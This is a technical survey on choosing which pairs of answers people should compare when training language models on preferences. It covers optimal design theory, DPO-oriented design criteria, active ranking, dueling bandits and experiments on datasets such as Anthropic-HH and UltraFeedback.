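Ranking m alternatives means estimating m − 1 independent score gaps, so a design must compare at least m − 1 distinct pairs. Kahle and colleagues prove that if a design with exactly m − 1 pairs is D-optimal, its pairs form a path, which links all the alternatives in a single line with no branches.

If m − 1 lines connect m points, they must form a tree. The determinant then has a single term, which is largest when each pair in the tree gets the same share, 1/(m − 1).

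Now consider a pair (i, j) that the design leaves out. The estimate of its score gap is the sum of the gaps along the route from i to j, so the variances along the route add up too. Writing λ for p(1 − p), the Kiefer–Wolfowitz condition becomes

λ_ij × (sum of 1/λ over the pairs on the route from i to j) ≤ 1

Kahle and colleagues prove by contradiction that the tree cannot branch, meaning that no alternative has three or more neighbours. If it did branch, they show, the outer alternatives could be removed one by one, with the design for the rest staying optimal, until only a star of four alternatives remained. They then use computer algebra to confirm that no scores satisfy the conditions for the star.

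A shorter argument also works. Of the three neighbours, two are on the same side of the central alternative, either both at least as good or both no better. The gap between those two is no wider than the wider of their gaps to the centre, so their λ is at least as large as the λ for that wider gap. The term for the wider gap alone therefore makes the left side of the condition at least 1, and adding the other term makes it greater than 1. Comparing the two neighbours directly would therefore improve the design.

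By the same reasoning, no alternative on the path can have two neighbours that are both better or both worse than it. The path must therefore run through the alternatives in order of reward, so each is compared only with those ranked just above and just below it.

For three alternatives with scores 0, s and 2s, the condition becomes 2λ(2s) ≤ λ(s), which holds once s reaches about 1.06. At that spacing, the better of two neighbours wins 74% of the time. When the scores are closer together, the best design also uses some labels to compare the best alternative with the worst. When they are far apart, those labels add almost no information. With four very unequal alternatives, only three of the six pairs are worth comparing, and Kahle and colleagues calculate that dividing observations equally among all six then requires twice as many as the path.

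A developer must already know the ranking to lay out such a path. Path designs also have no loops, so the developer can't use their labels to check whether people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. The theorem applies to alternatives without shared features, for which close contests are always the most informative.

### Designing for the final policy

The D-criterion measures how precisely all the weights are estimated, but a developer mainly wants a good policy, and some weights hardly affect it. Han and colleagues derive a criterion from the policy itself. In their set-up, the developer generates a pool of answers to each prompt from the reference policy, draws n pairs from a design D, has people label them and trains the policy with DPO. They measure success by how far the trained policy falls short of the best achievable value of the training objective, which is average reward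 minus the KL penalty.

The derivation has three steps. First, the shortfall equals β times the KL divergence from the trained policy to the optimal one. If the policy's parameters θ are close to their optimal values θ*, with an error of Δ, this is about

(β/2) ΔᵀI(θ*)Δ

I(θ*) is the Fisher information of the policy, not of the labels. It measures how strongly the answer probabilities change with each parameter. For a policy that is linear in the features, it is the covariance of the features across the optimal policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts.

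Second, the design determines how large Δ is likely to be. Let g be the gradient of the reward gap that DPO infers from the policy. In the linear case, g is β times the feature difference. Han and colleagues define Σ_D as the average of ggᵀ over the design and show that the covariance of Δ is at most a constant times Σ_D†/n. The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which leaves out directions that no comparison can measure, such as raising the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount.

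Third, combining the two gives a shortfall of order

(1/n) × tr(I(θ*)Σ_D†)

This is a weighted trace criterion in which an error counts in proportion to its effect on the policy.

Han and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the shortfall of DPO is, with high probability, at most a constant times this quantity. They also prove that, averaged over a prior on θ*, the shortfall of any method that learns from the same labels is at least a smaller constant times the average of this quantity. A developer who wants a better policy from n labels therefore has to reduce the trace, and changing the training algorithm can reduce the shortfall by at most a constant factor.

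That factor can be large, however. Σ_D leaves out p(1 − p), as does Guo and colleagues' formula. The theory assumes bounded rewards, which keep p(1 − p) far enough from zero for the constants to absorb it. But the criterion gives a pair with a clear favorite the same value as an evenly matched pair with the same feature difference, although the evenly matched pair is much more informative. The criterion therefore works better for a narrow policy whose answers are similar in quality than for a pool with some obviously bad answers.

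The optimal parameters θ* are unknown before labelling, so Han and colleagues use the reference policy's parameters instead. This is a reasonable guess because the KL penalty keeps the optimal policy near the reference. They prove that the resulting trace is within a constant factor of the best one, where the constant depends on the distance between the two sets of parameters.

The guarantees also depend on the condition, mentioned earlier, that rules out pools of near-duplicates. For every prompt and every direction in which the policy can learn, two candidates must have features that differ by at least some Δ_g > 0 along that direction. This is hard for real pools to meet, since eight answers can differ in at most seven independent directions and a language model's features have many more.

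Narrowing weakens the guarantee even when the condition holds. In the proof, the constant in the upper bound grows as 1/(p_min²Δ_g²), where p_min is a lower limit on the probability of any candidate answer. If that limit falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the constant becomes 100 times larger. The bound describes the worst case, so the actual shortfall may grow much less.

### The experiments

Han and colleagues first ran two simulations in which the theory's assumptions held exactly. They compared four designs: the optimal design, which uses the true θ*; the plug-in design; uniform sampling over all pairs; and sampling answers from the reference policy. In one simulation, each answer had its own parameter, the reference policy was very uneven, and the rewards were close together. In the other, answers shared features and the reference policy was concentrated on a few of them.

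The plug-in design did almost as well as the optimal one in both simulations. Uniform sampling needed more labels, and its disadvantage was clearest at small budgets when answers shared features. Sampling by reference probability did worst, and in the first simulation it barely improved as the budget grew.

For language models, the team computed the design without using any labels. They took each answer's features from the model's last hidden state, then estimated I(θ₀), where θ₀ is the reference policy's parameters, by fitting a linear approximation to that policy's log-probabilities. They then found the design with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which minimises a function over a set of shares by repeatedly moving weight towards the most useful pair.

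| Experiment | Model | Pool | Budget | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, choosing prompts | GPT-2-large | 1,000 prompts with 2 answers each | 175 pairs | The first 175 prompts |
| IMDb, choosing answers | GPT-2-large | 175 prompts with 8 answers each | 1 pair per prompt | The first 2 answers |
| Anthropic-HH | Pythia-2.8B | 160,800 existing pairs | 80,400 or 96,480 pairs | The first pairs in the dataset |

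Both IMDb experiments used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of the human reward. In both, the plug-in design gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the reference policy. The error bars are based on 30 independent runs of the experiment on choosing prompts and 80 of the one on choosing answers.

Anthropic-HH is a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's preferred ones on 500 test prompts at each of three sampling temperatures. The plug-in design had the higher win rate at both budgets and all three temperatures. With 500 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the consistency across settings is more convincing than any one comparison.

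The baselines in the language-model experiments were weak because they took whichever pairs came first. The results therefore show that the design beats no selection, but not that it beats a simple rule such as discarding near-duplicates. Each Anthropic-HH example has only two answers, so that experiment tests the choice of examples, not the choice of which answers to compare for a given prompt. The IMDb experiment with eight answers per prompt is the closest to what a developer faces when a model's outputs are converging.

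### A policy that almost always gives the same answer

Applying Han and colleagues' formulas to a small example that isn't in their paper suggests how much a simple rule could achieve. Suppose the optimal policy gives answer A with probability 0.98 and answers B and C with probability 0.01 each, and each answer has its own parameter. Then I(θ*) is diag(π) − ππᵀ, where π is the list of the three probabilities.

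Two independent draws from this policy are identical 96% of the time. Σ_D for independent draws is 2β²I(θ*), by the identity behind the earlier formula for random pairs. The two matrices cancel in the trace, leaving 1/(2β²) times the number of independent reward gaps. There are two such gaps, so the result is 1/β².

If the developer discards identical pairs before anyone reads them, the whole labeling budget goes to the 3.94% of draws in which the two responses differ. Σ_D grows by a factor of 1/0.0394, and the trace falls to about 0.04/β². Reaching the same accuracy takes about 1/25 as many labels.

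| Design | A against B or C | B against C | Identical pairs | Trace × β² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 3.92% | 0.02% | 96.06% | 1 |
| Independent draws, identical pairs discarded | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0 | 0.039 |
| Equal shares for the three distinct pairs | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.039 |
| Best possible design | 84% | 16% | 0 | 0.037 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from discarding duplicates, and optimising the shares afterwards gains only another 7%.

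The trace for independent draws would still be 1/β² if the policy gave each answer a third of the time. A narrow policy yields less information per random label, but errors about its rare answers also matter less, and the two effects cancel exactly under this criterion. The narrow policy leaves more room for improvement, though, because discarding identical pairs saves 96% of the labels, compared with a third for the even policy.

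### Rare answers

Sampling by reference probability did so badly in the simulations that the table's results are puzzling. Discarding identical pairs and giving equal shares lead to the same trace for any number of answers and any probabilities. The simulated rule differed slightly because it drew two answers without replacement, but its trace is usually similar.

Suppose, for example, that the probabilities are 0.98 for A, 0.0199 for B and 0.0001 for C, and that the budget is 200 labels.

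| Design | Expected labels that involve C | Trace × β² |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing by probability, without replacement | 1 | 0.040 |
| Equal shares | 133 | 0.039 |
| Best possible design | 15 | 0.022 |

Equal shares put more labels on C than it needs, and drawing by probability leaves it almost untested. Their traces are about the same, but the trace describes the shortfall only when there are enough labels for the errors to be small. Drawing by probability leaves a 37% chance that nobody compares C with anything. If C appears once and wins, its best-fitting reward is infinite, as in Li and Xu's warning, and a policy trained to fit that reward fully would give C every time.

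Han and colleagues' proof reflects this danger. It requires enough labels for the comparisons actually drawn to resemble the design. That number is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D, which measures how well the design covers the direction it covers least. In this example, at a 90% confidence level, the proof requires about 6,400 labels for drawing by probability and 48 for equal shares. Fewer labels may be enough, but these numbers are consistent with a rule that hardly improved as the budget grew. A developer who samples pairs from a narrow policy and filters out the duplicates could have the same problem.

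Even the best design under this criterion puts little weight on answers that the policy has nearly stopped giving. In the three-answer examples, the trace is a sum over pairs of answers, and each term contains the product of the two answers' probabilities under the optimal policy. An answer with zero probability adds nothing, however uncertain its reward. That is correct if the probabilities are those of the optimal policy, but the plug-in design takes them from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent answer with probability 0.0001, and its reward is 1 higher than that of the usual answer. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would give the excellent answer 69% of the time, yet the plug-in design gives it almost no weight. If the developer draws eight candidates from the reference policy, the chance that they include this answer is less than 1 in 1,000.

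## How do active ranking algorithms spend comparisons on close contests?

The designs described so far aim for accurate rewards or a better policy. But to pick the best of 16 candidate answers as a training example, or the best two of six versions of a model, a developer only needs to get the order right around the cut-off. Active ranking algorithms select comparisons adaptively to find that order. They stop comparing items whose place is already clear and use the remaining labels on close contests.

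### What closeness costs

Suppose n people compare answers A and B. The usual 95% confidence interval for A's win rate extends 1.96 × √(0.25/n) on either side of the observed rate, and we can conclude which answer people prefer once the interval excludes 50%. If the observed rate equals the true one, this takes about 96 labels when A wins 60% of the time, 384 at 55% and 9,604 at 51%. A developer with 10,000 labels could therefore spend nearly all of them on one pair as close as 51%.

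Even these counts give only about a 50% chance of determining the order, because the observed rate falls below the true rate about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many labels.

When every answer has its own score, a label on the 51% pair narrows the estimate of the reward gap about as much as any label could. The order is hard to establish because the gap is only 0.04, so the estimate must be very precise to rule out zero.

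Active algorithms also need wider confidence intervals than usual. If a developer recalculates a 95% interval after every label and stops as soon as it excludes 50%, chance alone will eventually produce a "winner" between two equally good answers.

### Retiring items once their place is clear

*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) ranks items by a score τ, each item's probability of beating an opponent drawn at random from the others. Under the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, ranking by τ gives the same order as ranking by reward. The score is also meaningful when preferences follow neither model, for instance when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

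To find the top k of n items with at most a probability δ of error, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compare each unresolved item with a random opponent, which may be an item that has already retired.
2. Update each unresolved item's share of wins, and sort the items by it.
3. Retire an item into the top group if its share is more than 4α above that of the item in place k + 1, or into the bottom group if it is more than 4α below that of the item in place k.
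4. Lower k by one for each item that has just entered the top group, and stop when no items are left.

After t rounds, α = √(log(125 n log(1.12t)/δ)/t). With probability at least 1 − δ, every unresolved item's share stays within α of its true score in every round, so the developer can check the results as often as needed. The margin of 4α allows for error in the item's own share and for uncertainty about which item belongs at the cut-off.

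These margins are very cautious. With five items and δ = 0.1, an item would need a lead of 41 percentage points after 1,000 rounds. In a simulation with five items, Heckel and colleagues used a formula that requires only about 7 points after the same number of rounds, and the algorithm still met its error target.

Random opponents keep the method simple, because an item then wins each comparison with probability τ, whatever the pattern of preferences. But they waste labels when only two finalists remain. If there are many items of similar quality and the Bradley-Terry model holds, a short calculation suggests that comparing the finalists directly would settle their order with about a quarter as many labels. Under other patterns of preference, the winner of the direct comparison might not have the higher score.

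### How the cost depends on the gaps

Heckel and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to

Σ 1/(τ_i − τ_{k+1})² over the top k items + Σ 1/(τ_k − τ_i)² over the rest

Here τ_k and τ_{k+1} are the scores on either side of the cut-off. Each item's cost therefore depends on its distance from the cut-off. Take six answers with the following scores:

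| Answer | Score | Cost when finding the top 2 | Cost when finding the top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 44 | 11 |
| B | 0.62 | 2,500 | 35 |
| C | 0.60 | 2,500 | 44 |
| D | 0.45 | 35 | 44 |
| E | 0.33 | 12 | 14 |
| F | 0.25 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | | 5,098 | 156 |

The totals show the relative number of comparisons needed, not exact label counts. Finding the top two takes about 33 times as many comparisons as finding the top three, because the top-two cut-off falls between B and C, which are almost tied. Those two answers account for 98% of the top-two total.

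No algorithm can avoid this dependence on the gaps. A second population might like C just enough more to move it across the cut-off, and an algorithm that is reliable for both populations has to tell them apart. Heckel and colleagues measure the evidence for this with the KL divergence between the results the two populations would produce. They show that the total divergence must be at least log(1/(2δ)), and that each comparison involving C contributes at most 16 times the squared gap. With a gap of 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the item must take part in at least 360 comparisons on average. The proof assumes that all true win probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8.

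Adaptive selection can save many comparisons. In *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah and Wainwright study the same task with randomly chosen pairs. Random selection gives every item about as many comparisons as the closest contest needs, so the total is of order n log n/(τ_k − τ_{k+1})². If neighbouring scores are about 1/n apart, the adaptive algorithm needs on the order of n² comparisons and random selection needs n³, ignoring logarithms. The advantage largely disappears if all the top items have one score and all the others have another, since every item is then equally close to the cut-off.

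### Why the Bradley-Terry model hardly helps

The counting algorithm makes no assumption about how rewards produce verdicts. One would expect an algorithm that knows Bradley-Terry to be true to need far fewer labels, but Heckel and colleagues prove that it can save at most a logarithmic factor when outcomes are noisy. If all win probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8, any reliable algorithm needs on average at least

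0.164 × log(1/(2δ)) × the sum of inverse squared gaps

even if it knows the Bradley-Terry formula. For the Thurstone model, the constant is 0.169. The counting algorithm's cost grows with the same sum, multiplied by a logarithmic factor.

This is because the formula does not determine any item's reward. Moving one item's reward just past the cut-off produces another valid Bradley-Terry model with nearly the same win probabilities, and only more labels can distinguish the two. However, the theorem is about how the number of labels needed grows, so it does not rule out savings by a constant factor. Needing a quarter as many labels would matter a great deal to a developer who can collect only 10,000.

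The exception is when outcomes are nearly certain. If the better item always wins, ranking becomes ordinary sorting, and an algorithm that exploits this can find the best of n items with about n log n comparisons. The counting algorithm needs about n² log n because neighbouring items' scores differ by only 1/(n − 1), so it must compare them with many random opponents to separate them, although a single direct comparison would do. This exception matters less when a policy's answers have become similar in quality, since few verdicts are then certain.

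Heckel and colleagues also simulated the search for the best of ten items. They compared the counting algorithm with PLPAC, a sorting-based method for Bradley-Terry data, and with Beat the Mean, which requires preferences to follow a consistent order. When the data followed the Bradley-Terry model, the counting algorithm usually needed fewer comparisons than the other two. The other two did better when the most lopsided win probability was close to 1.

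Another simulation started from a Bradley-Terry model and replaced a growing fraction of the win probabilities with random numbers between 0 and 1. The counting algorithm kept finding the correct item with about as many comparisons as its theory predicts. The other two algorithms failed often and needed many more comparisons, even when the win probabilities departed only slightly from the Bradley-Terry model.

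This is good evidence that an algorithm can depend heavily on its preference model, but the test favours the counting algorithm. The "correct" item was the one with the highest chance of beating a random opponent, which is what the counting algorithm measures. The replacements were also drastic, since an item's chance of beating another could change from 90% to 10%. As Heckel and colleagues acknowledge, the other two algorithms were not designed for such data.

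### Fixed confidence and fixed budgets

So far the developer has chosen an acceptable error rate and collected labels until the algorithm reached it, which is called the fixed-confidence setting. In the fixed-budget setting, the developer chooses the number of labels and tries to minimize the chance of error. Successive Rejects, a well-known fixed-budget method, divides the budget into phases and drops the item with the worst results after each phase.

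The fixed-budget problem is harder in one respect. A fixed-confidence algorithm can keep collecting labels when the results are ambiguous, but a fixed-budget algorithm has to plan how to use its labels without knowing how close the contests are. In *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016), Carpentier and Locatelli prove that this lack of knowledge raises the lowest error probability an algorithm can guarantee. With K options and a budget of T, every algorithm has some problem on which its error probability is at least of order exp(−T/(H log K)), up to constants in the exponent, where H measures the problem's difficulty. This is larger than the exp(−T/H) one might hope for.

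With fixed confidence, a single algorithm can achieve the lowest possible expected number of samples on every problem, in the limit of very small error rates. *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) proves that with a fixed budget and at least three options, no algorithm is best on every problem. The proof uses a benchmark that divides the samples among the options in fixed shares, chosen by someone who already knows the true scores, much like a locally optimal design. For any adaptive algorithm, there is a problem with K options on which it needs at least 1 + log(K)/8 times as many samples as this benchmark to reach the same very small error rate, or at least 35% more for 16 options.

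Both results concern options that a developer samples one at a time, but they are relevant to pairwise comparisons because comparing an item with random opponents amounts to sampling its score.

### When to stop separating two answers

In the example with six answers, most of the comparisons went to deciding whether B or C belonged in the top two. If either would do, the developer can skip that contest. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm that tolerates up to h wrong members in the top k. It looks for k − h items that clearly belong at the top and n − k − h that clearly belong at the bottom, then places the remaining 2h arbitrarily. Allowing one mistake in the top two lowers the figure for the example from 5,098 to 54.

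The algorithm also needed far fewer comparisons in a simulation with realistic scores, which came from a survey in which people compared 263 environmental proposals for New York City. The task was to find the top 35 proposals, and the number of comparisons fell roughly in proportion to h.

A developer can use the training objective to work out the value of resolving a close contest. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often and β is 0.1. If the developer treats the answers as tied, their probabilities stay equal. Knowing the reward gap means the developer can shift probability towards the better answer.

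| True win rate of the better answer | Reward gap | Labels needed to exclude a tie | Gain in the objective from knowing the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 96 | 0.135 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 384 | 0.044 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 9,604 | 0.002 |

The 51% contest needs 100 times as many labels as the 60% contest, and its result is worth about 1/68 as much, so it makes sense to set a tolerance in advance. If a lead smaller than 55% to 45% doesn't matter, a developer who sees an even split after 384 labels can call the pair a tie and move to other pairs.

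An algorithm can sometimes find the best item without settling that item's closest contest. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, study the search for an item that beats every other item head to head. Suppose A beats B only 51% of the time but C beats B 70% of the time. B can't be the overall winner because it loses to C, and showing that C beats B takes about 1/400 as many labels as showing that A beats B. The algorithm also needs labels to find an opponent like C.

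This shortcut does not exist under Bradley-Terry, where the best item is always every other item's strongest opponent. The shortcut could help with human judgments if people weigh different qualities in different pairs.

### Dueling bandits and the best item's contest with itself

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In a dueling bandit, it chooses two options each time and sees only which one wins. The learner usually aims to keep regret low. Regret is the total amount by which the chosen options fall short of the best one, so the learner has to explore while limiting its use of poor options.

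Double Thompson sampling, a method that Wu and Liu (2016) present in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, does this by drawing random guesses from its current beliefs. For each pair, it keeps a probability distribution over the win rate based on past results. Each round has two stages:

1. Draw a plausible win rate for every pair. Among the options that could still be the overall winner, choose the one that beats the most others according to these draws.
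2. Draw new win rates for the other options against the one just chosen, and set its win rate against itself to exactly 50%. Choose the option with the highest rate as the opponent, leaving out any that almost certainly beat the first choice.

Suppose A is the best answer and has won 60 of 100 contests with its only rival, B. If the learner chooses A in the first stage, B's newly sampled win rate against A will exceed 50% only about 2% of the time. In the other 98% of cases, A's 50% rate against itself is the highest, so the learner compares A with itself.

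Wu and Liu point out that a good dueling-bandit algorithm will eventually compare the winner with itself. This is ideal for minimizing regret because both options are the best one. But the result provides no information about people's preferences, since either copy wins half the time whatever people think of it. Wu and Liu design their algorithm to allow such comparisons while ensuring that it does not get stuck comparing an inferior option with itself.

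Whether the outcome is desirable depends on who sees the answers. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between learning from users of a live product, where both answers should be good, and learning from paid annotators, where the answers' quality matters only through its effect on what the model learns from the labels. A developer paying for labels is in the second setting, where comparing two copies of the best answer wastes money.

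Forbidding identical pairs does not remove the conflict between the two aims. Saxena, Chen and Liu (2021) forbade them in the simulations for *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits*, which had three or five options and 5,000 runs per condition. With double Thompson sampling, almost every participant saw the best option, and regret was much lower than when pairs were chosen uniformly at random. But uniform sampling needed fewer participants for an 80% chance of detecting the differences between options, averaged over pairs. The bandit algorithm used most of its comparisons on pairs that included the best option, leaving few for the other pairs.

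### What carries over to language models

These algorithms apply most directly when the items stay the same. A developer comparing six finished models can run hundreds of contests between any two of them, and can do the same with a fixed pool of answers to one prompt. For example, *Duel-Evolve* (2026) uses double Thompson sampling with a Bradley-Terry model to search for the best candidate answer, with the language model itself as the judge.

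Training on human preferences is different because the policy writes new answers each time. If a developer spreads 10,000 labels over 10,000 prompts, each prompt gets one label, so no answer builds up a record of wins. Labels on one prompt can inform another only because answers share features.

With shared features, labels on one pair can settle a close contest between two other answers. In the earlier case of a single feature with a true weight of 1, a pair with a feature difference of 0.04 has a win rate of 51%, so comparing its two answers directly takes about 9,604 labels. But the better answer is the one with more of the feature, so the developer only needs to establish that people like the feature. Using pairs with a difference of 2.4, this would take about nine labels by the information formula. The formula is rough for so few labels, but the saving is still large.

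Heckel and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out. They show that knowing the Bradley-Terry curve saves few comparisons when every item has its own unrelated score. A reward model that scores answers by their shared features relies on a much stronger assumption, which accounts for most of the saving. If the features leave out something people care about, those nine labels could make the model confidently wrong.

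Shared features help much less when offsetting strengths leave two answers nearly tied, as in the earlier pair where one answer was clearer and the other warmer. The developer can't learn how people weigh clarity against warmth from pairs that differ only in clarity. Pairs with a more extreme trade-off between the two would help, but the developer may still need thousands of labels to find the better answer.

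The developer can still retire resolved contests, but by testing feature differences instead of individual answers. For a candidate pair with feature difference δ, the developer can use all the labels collected so far to calculate a confidence interval for the reward gap w·δ. The pair can be retired if the interval excludes zero, because the order is then clear under the reward model, or if the whole interval lies within the chosen tolerance, because the order then hardly matters. The remaining pairs are candidates for the next batch. ActiveDPO applies a related idea to DPO. According to *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), it selects pairs using an uncertainty measure inspired by neural dueling bandits and based on the language model's own gradients.

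## Should people compare near-ties or clearly unequal answers?

Researchers have recommended near-ties, moderately unequal pairs and very unequal pairs, and experiments support each recommendation. They disagree mostly because the labels serve different purposes. A developer who must predict the preferred answer in every pair needs people to compare near-ties. For estimating rewards accurately, moderately unequal pairs are usually the most informative. If the labels are used directly for DPO, very unequal pairs seem to work best, provided that the candidate answers differ that much.

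Suppose a reward model has estimated the reward gap for four pairs, each with a confidence interval of two standard deviations on either side.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Half-width of interval | Half-width minus gap | p(1 − p) × variance | Gap plus half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.0006 | 0.12 |
| Near-tie with a real trade-off | 0.1 | 1.5 | **1.4** | 0.14 | 1.6 |
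| Moderately unequal | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 | **0.21** | 3.9 |
| Very unequal | 5 | 3 | −2 | 0.015 | **8** |

The last three columns each represent one of the recommendations, and each is highest for a different pair. Entropy sampling selects only for the smallest estimated gap, so it would choose the near-duplicate.

### Near-ties, to get every preference right

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun consider a collection of prompts with two answers each and aim to predict the preferred answer in every pair. This requires only the sign of each reward gap, which is clear once the gap's confidence interval excludes zero, however wide the interval is. The D- and G-criteria measure uncertainty but don't account for whether an interval includes zero, so they can keep allocating labels to pairs whose order is already clear.

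Zhao and Jun instead look for the design that minimises the largest value, over all pairs, of

standard deviation of the estimated gap / |true gap|

A gap of 0.1 must then be estimated ten times as precisely as a gap of 1. The number of labels needed is roughly proportional to ρ, the square of this minimum.

The true gaps are unknown, so the algorithm works in rounds. It begins with a G-optimal batch to get rough weights. In each later round, it computes a design for the pairs still in doubt, collects labels, and drops every pair whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold, which halves each round. At the end, people label all the selected pairs again, and the developer fits the final reward model to the new labels alone. This expensive last step is needed because the confidence bound in the proof doesn't hold if the labels used to fit the model also influenced which pairs were chosen.

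With high probability, the final model gets every sign right. The number of labels it needs grows with ρ, apart from logarithmic factors and some overhead for stable estimates. Zhao and Jun also prove that any method with an error probability of at most δ needs at least 8κρ × log(1/(2.4δ)) labels, where κ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest gap. If the largest gap is 2, 8κ is 0.84. If it is 5, 8κ is only 0.05, and the upper and lower bounds are much further apart. The guarantee is therefore tightest when the answers are close in quality, as they are under a narrow policy. But ρ grows with the inverse square of the smallest gap, and the theory excludes exact ties.

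A simpler greedy version labels the pair for which the interval's half-width minus the estimated gap is largest. Suppose 100 pairs each test a different feature, and 99 of the gaps are 1 and the other is 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule that always labels the pair with the widest interval needs 100/0.1², or 10,000 labels, because it spreads them almost evenly across the pairs. The greedy rule needs 100 + 1/0.1², or 200 labels.

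Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on the human labels in Anthropic-HH, training only a linear layer on top of a fixed 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Over 50 runs, the model predicted held-out preferences more accurately with the greedy rule than with random selection or four other rules. The D-optimal rule started well and then levelled off, while entropy sampling started slowly but nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun say the D-optimal rule levelled off because it ignores the labels, but this explanation is incomplete because their formula for the rule includes win probabilities estimated from the labels.

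They also had the reward models choose the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 prompts. When two other reward models judged the choices, the greedy rule did better than all five alternatives, but its lead over D-optimal selection was fairly small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Entropy sampling did poorly in an experiment with artificial data containing 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. The feature differences in the hard pairs were small and, apart from a small part due to the reward gap, all lay along one direction. Entropy sampling concentrated on these pairs, learned little about the other directions, and settled far fewer preferences than any other method. A pool full of near-duplicates could have the same effect.

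### Moderate gaps, to measure rewards accurately

The D-optimal rule of Shen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a 2025 conference under the title *Active Reward Modeling*, applies the D-criterion to a batch of pairs. Instead of adding pairs one at a time, as Guo and colleagues do, the method starts from the whole pool and calculates how quickly the determinant would fall if each pair counted for slightly less. For a pair with feature difference δ, the answer is proportional to

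p(1 − p) δᵀM⁻¹δ

where M is the information in the whole pool. The developer labels the pairs with the highest values. These have answers that differ in ways few other pairs cover, and the verdict isn't a foregone conclusion. The shortcut can still select two almost identical pairs, because each gets its score without regard to whether the other is in the batch.

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing pairs, using prompts from Anthropic-HH and answers from three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each round had 500 prompts with ten answers each, giving 22,500 possible pairs. An existing reward model, used in place of people, labeled between 125 and 1,000 of them. The tests measured how well the reward model trained on these labels ranked 500 new answers to each prompt, and how good its top choice was.

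The D-optimal rule and a version that also counts the information in past labels did best, ahead of entropy sampling and a rule that selects pairs with the largest estimated reward gaps. Their results also varied least between runs. A demonstration with two features suggests why. Entropy sampling compared points with similar rewards, and the largest-gap rule compared a few extreme points with many others. The D-optimal rule covered a wide range of points but often compared several of them with the same point, which puts their rewards on a common scale.

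All the rules became more efficient when the labeler could compare answers to different prompts, and entropy sampling improved most. Comparing across prompts could be useful when a model gives nearly the same answer every time to any one prompt. But the simulated labeler scored all answers on one scale, while a person may not know whether a good recipe is better than a good translation.

### Large gaps, to fine-tune with DPO

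*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for choosing pairs and tests it on both reward models and fine-tuned policies. For each prompt, 30 open models from 12 families each wrote an answer. The models had 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so the answers varied greatly in quality. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimated each answer's reward, with lower and upper bounds based on how much the networks disagreed.

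They proposed two selection rules. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random reward for each answer within its bounds and picks the answer with the highest draw. It then draws new rewards and picks the answer with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest possible gap, measured from the upper bound of one answer to the lower bound of the other. Both rules build on the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues (2025) that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than how good either answer is.

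A language model, Qwen 3 235B, labeled the pairs instead of people. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average won. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, its choices matched human ones 62.7% of the time.

The team used the labelled pairs to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, once with DPO and once as a reward model. In the table, the fine-tuning gain is the average improvement across four benchmarks, and the reward-model gain is the improvement on RewardBench 2.

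| Rule | Pair selected | Average score gap | Fine-tuning gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random answers and one of the rest | 0.94 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30, after scoring them all | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Answers from a large and a small Qwen model | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
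| InfoMax | Pair with the most uncertain win probability | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers likely to be the best | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong answer and its closest rival | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | Likely best and likely worst | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest possible gap | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced better models than fine-tuning on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule, or by the dueling-bandit rules. Reward models needed more data, about 40,000 pairs, to match training on the complete original dataset. Both methods reduce only the number of labels needed, because the system still generates 30 answers to every prompt.

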